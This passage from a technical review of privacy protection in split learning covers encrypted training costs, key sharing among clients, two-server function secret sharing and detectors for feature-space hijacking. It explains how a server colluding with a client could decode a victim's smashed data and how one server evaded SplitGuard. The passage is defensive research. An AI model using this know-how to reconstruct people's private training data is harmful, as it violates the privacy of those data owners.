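This step appears to reopen the leak. The server knows its weights before and after the update, and with learning rate $\eta$ it can work out

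$$G_w = \frac{w_{old} - w_{new}}{\eta}$$

Rounding errors in the encrypted arithmetic would make the result less accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues tested the leak only in the earlier protocol. $G_o$ also reveals the labels, because with the usual classification loss only the true class's entry is negative.

### What encryption costs

One pass through the heart recordings in batches of four took 8,101 seconds under the revised protocol, compared with 8.56 seconds without encryption. The parties exchanged about 7,000 times as much data, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.5%. The earlier protocol was more accurate, at 85.3%, but took 50,318 seconds. One pass through a second set of longer recordings took nearly 28 hours under the revised protocol.

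The server in these tests ran only one layer, so the client still did most of the work that split learning is supposed to move to the server. Adding layers is difficult because homomorphic encryption cannot apply steps such as ReLU directly. The server has to approximate them with polynomials, and each multiplication adds error to the encrypted data. After a certain number of multiplications, the server must refresh the data through a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

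*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) reduced the overhead by reversing the arrangement. The server runs the first layers with encrypted weights, and the client runs the last layers on unencrypted numbers and keeps the labels. Training was up to 210 times faster than with earlier privacy-preserving methods. However, the server also stores the inputs, so the system protects only the labels unless the client encrypts the inputs too, which adds overhead. Kanpak and colleagues consider one client and assume that it does not collude with the server.

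Encrypted training is still getting faster. *ReBoot* (2025) cut the time it takes by a factor of up to 8.83, but describes encrypted training of deep networks as a major open challenge.

### Who holds the secret key

The simplest way to extend encryption to several clients is to give them all the same secret key, but this fails if even one of them colludes with the server. The server forwards the victim's encrypted smashed data to the colluding client, which decrypts them and applies its decoder as before. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes the same weakness in federated learning, where the server holds the honest clients' encrypted updates and any dishonest client holds the key.

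If each client has its own key, a colluding client cannot decrypt the victim's data. This works well once training has finished, because the server can use the same readable weights for everyone and return each client's results encrypted under that client's key. During training, each update combines the server's weights with data encrypted under the current client's key, so the next client cannot continue training from the updated weights. Nguyen and colleagues' decryption step would avoid this problem, but it gives the server the readable weights that may expose the smashed data.

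Another defence is multi-key encryption, which allows calculations on data encrypted under different keys. In the scheme from *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025), decrypting a result requires the secret key of every party whose data went into it. The server's weights would soon depend on every client's data, so every client would have to help decrypt them.

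A threshold scheme instead creates one key and splits it among the parties from the start. *POSEIDON* (2020), a system for training neural networks across several data owners, gives all parties a public key for encryption and divides the matching secret key among them. Decryption requires every party, so even if all but one collude, they cannot decrypt the remaining party's data by themselves. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) requires every party for both decryption and bootstrapping.

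Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure when the server colludes with up to $L-1$ of $L$ clients. Each client encrypts its model update under its own secret key, and the clients jointly decrypt only the average. Earlier multiparty schemes had to add a very large amount of noise during decryption to protect the keys, which could easily double the data sent. The new scheme tracks the encryption noise and cancels it, so it needs much less added noise.

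The proof guarantees only that the colluders learn nothing beyond the average and their own inputs, from which $L-1$ colluding clients could still work out the victim's update. The scheme also covers only averaging. In SplitFed, it would hide individual client-side models from the fed server, but every client would still receive the average, which a colluding client needs to train a decoder. The scheme in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* also protects model updates but not smashed data, and it stays secure if fewer than a third of the parties that help with decryption drop out or collude.

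Applying a threshold key to split learning would create two further problems. The clients might have to decrypt something for every batch, so a client that went offline could halt training. Honest clients also cannot tell what an encrypted message contains, so a malicious server could present the victim's smashed data as an ordinary result, and the other clients would help decrypt it. An honest-but-curious server would not do this, because it follows the protocol.

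Sending results to only one client reduces the second risk. *POSEIDON* includes a joint operation that the parties could use to switch an encrypted result to the victim's own key without reading it. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) describes a similar method for a client using a model with several owners. The owners jointly remove their part of the encryption, and only the client can remove the rest.

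Servers can also hold the shares of the key. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), several servers must all cooperate to decrypt, so a single honest server can stop the others from decrypting. Clients hold no part of the key, so a colluding client cannot help the servers decrypt. This removes the need to trust clients, but at least one server must be trusted instead.

### Two servers and masked smashed data

Function secret sharing uses two servers and avoids homomorphic encryption. Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024), in *Make Split, not Hijack*, combined it with split learning as follows:

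1. The client adds a random mask $\alpha$ to its smashed data and sends the result, $x = z + \alpha$, to both servers.
2. For each function that the servers must apply, a key-generation step produces two shares, $f_0$ and $f_1$, with the mask built in. Each server receives one.
3. Each server applies its share to $x$. The two outputs look random, but they add up to the correct result for $z$.
4. The servers continue through their layers and back again in the same way. They send the client their shares of the cut-layer gradient, and the client adds them together.

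Suppose the servers apply ReLU to the smashed value 11, masked by adding 50. Both see 61. One might compute 37 and the other −26, which add up to 11.

To apply ReLU, the servers must test whether $z$ is positive, which means testing whether $x$ is greater than $\alpha$. Each server follows the bits of $x$ down a binary tree. The servers' internal states differ as long as these bits match those of $\alpha$. At the first mismatch, a correction value built into the shares makes the states equal, so their later contributions cancel out. The remaining contributions give the result of the comparison, still divided between the two servers.

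Fully connected layers require multiplication, for which Khan and colleagues use Beaver triples. These are random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, which the servers hold only as shares. To multiply a hidden value $p$ by a hidden weight $q$, the servers reveal $d = p - a$ and $e = q - b$, then compute

$$pq = c + db + ea + de$$

With $p = 11$, $q = 2$, $a = 50$ and $b = 5$, the servers reveal $d = -39$ and $e = -3$. The formula gives $250 - 195 - 150 + 117 = 22$, which equals $pq$. The servers learn nothing about 11 or 2 from $d$ and $e$ because $a$ and $b$ are random.

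*Split Happens* extended the method to the U-shaped variant. In the 2024 version, the servers receive the labels and combine their shares to read the final prediction. The U-shaped variant hides both from the servers by moving the last layer to the client. The table compares each protected system with the same split network without protection. Times are for ten passes through the training data.

| Study and data | Accuracy without protection (%) | Accuracy with protection (%) | Time without protection (minutes) | Time with protection (minutes) |
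|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, MNIST | 99.2–99.3 | 96.9–97.3 | 1.4 | 161–220 |
| *Split Happens*, MNIST | 99.3 | 97.2 | 1.4 | 171 |
| *Split Happens*, Fashion-MNIST | 89.7 | 79.2 | 1.5 | 362 |
| *Split Happens*, CIFAR | 65.8 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 570 |

The method works well on handwritten digits, but the 20-point drop on CIFAR would make it hard to use. Function secret sharing may not be the cause, since AriaNN, an earlier system that applies it to the whole network, reached 65.6% on the same data. Training AriaNN took 2,234 minutes. The split version is faster because the client runs its own layers without protection.

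In the 2024 tests on MNIST, the parties exchanged about 1,336 megabytes during training, twice as much as without protection. Distributing the function shares adds 0.12 megabytes per batch, or about 560 megabytes over the run. Zhu and colleagues argue that the overhead of such joint computation defeats the purpose of split learning, which is efficiency. The protected system took over 100 times as long, which supports their argument, though a hospital with a small model might accept the delay.

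### When a client or the second server colludes

The security arguments for both systems cover an attacker that controls one of the two servers. *Split Happens* also assumes that this server can train a model similar to the client's. Neither study covers a second client that shares the victim's model, but the mask should protect the victim in that case too. If $\alpha$ is uniformly random over the whole range of possible values, and the sum wraps around at the end of that range, every masked value is equally likely whatever the smashed data are. One server therefore cannot recover the victim's data from the masked values, even with a perfect copy of the client-side model.

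The mask must be random over the whole range, a stricter requirement than the "sufficiently large" mask in the proofs. If $\alpha$ were always between 1,000 and 1,100, a masked value of 1,105 would show that $z$ was between 5 and 105. The victim also needs its own fresh masks, and the party that generates the function shares must not collude, because it knows $\alpha$.

If the two servers collude, they can combine their function shares to work out the mask and subtract it. This gives them the victim's smashed data, which a single server would have in ordinary split learning, and a colluding client could supply the model needed to decode the data. PrivDFS has the same weakness.

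The next table summarises both cases. The last column separates published results from what follows by applying them to several clients in split learning.

| Protection | A client colludes with one server | All the servers collude | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, one key for all clients | The client can decrypt the victim's smashed data | Only one server | Morona-Mínguez and colleagues state this for model updates; the same reasoning applies to smashed data |
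| Encryption, a separate key for each client | Smashed data stay encrypted, if no gradients or weights leak them | Only one server | Inferred |
| Encryption, key split among all clients | Smashed data stay encrypted unless every key holder helps | Only one server | Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove security for averaging; inferred for smashed data |
| Encryption, key split among servers | Smashed data stay encrypted | They can decrypt the smashed data | *PRoVeFL* describes this for model updates; inferred for smashed data |
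| Function secret sharing | Smashed data stay masked, if the victim's masks are secret and uniformly random | They can remove the mask | Published arguments cover one corrupt server; both cases of collusion are inferred |

Khan and colleagues call it realistic to assume that two independently hosted servers will not collude, and note that other two-server systems make the same assumption. Clients need to know who controls the servers, because one company could rent machines from two cloud providers. A group of hospitals could have one member run the second server, but if that hospital colluded with the first server, it could supply both the missing function shares and a copy of the client-side model.

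### Restricting access to the model

Other measures let the server see the smashed data but try to stop the attackers from getting a usable model or linking the data to a person.

Identity checks can stop a server from enrolling fake clients if someone other than the server's operator carries them out. The existing clients could approve each newcomer, or an independent body could issue credentials. These checks do not stop a genuine client from colluding, since it already has the model.

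**Limiting queries.** A service can cap how many inputs each user submits, or it can block unusual ones. This makes attacks harder for an outsider who can reach the model only through the service, but a colluding client runs its own copy of the model on its own machine, where the service cannot count its queries.

**Secure hardware.** A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the client's processor, could hold the client-side model. The model's distributor would first check the software running there, then send weights that only the protected area can decrypt. The client could submit data for training but could not copy the weights or see the smashed data, which the hardware would encrypt for the server.

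Of the measures in this group, only secure hardware can stop a client from running its model offline. But the client and server could still agree on a set of images, which the client would then submit as ordinary training data. The hardware could limit the number of inputs, but any limit high enough for useful training would probably also allow this attack, since a few hundred queries can be enough to train a decoder. Every client would also need suitable hardware, and a flaw in it could expose the weights.

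Clients could hide their identities by sending smashed data through a relay that removes their names and gives the server a temporary address for returning the gradients. This makes it harder to target a particular person, but the attackers could still decode every batch and look for identifying details afterwards. The relay must not collude with the server. When clients take turns, the training schedule may also reveal who sent each batch.

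### Why gradient checks miss collusion

Clients can inspect the gradients they receive for signs of feature-space hijacking, in which the server trains a client's model to produce outputs that the server can invert. In SplitGuard, clients occasionally send examples with false labels, which produce unusual gradients in honest training but not in hijacked training.

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed how a server could evade SplitGuard. The server also trains an honest model, uses it to spot examples with false labels, and returns honest gradients only for those examples. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions were about as good as those from hijacking with no SplitGuard in place.

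Their own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, needs no false labels. The client measures the cosine similarity between pairs of gradients, which shows how closely they point in the same direction, and computes

$$G = \overline{\cos}_{\text{same label}} - \overline{\cos}_{\text{different labels}}$$

Training a classifier tends to push examples of the same class in similar directions, so $G$ is positive. A hijacking server's loss doesn't use the labels, so in theory the two averages should be equal and $G$ should be close to zero. The detector also measures how smoothly the similarities change over time and how much the two sets overlap. It starts at the 50th training step, and if its score indicates hijacking, the client stops training and warns the other clients.

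Fu and colleagues found that the new detector worked against ordinary hijacking, their own evasion method and four attempts to evade it. But they assume that all clients are honest, so their tests do not cover collusion. A colluding server can train the intended model and return the correct gradients. The victim then receives the same messages as it would from an honest server, so testing them cannot reveal the collusion.

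Shabbir and colleagues point out that split learning lacks robust ways to verify that training was done correctly. Better verification would help against altered gradients and backdoors, but a colluding server could pass it by performing every training step correctly while keeping a copy of the data. A client could plant a distinctive false record and watch for it elsewhere. That would expose the collusion only if the attackers used or published the record where the client could see it.
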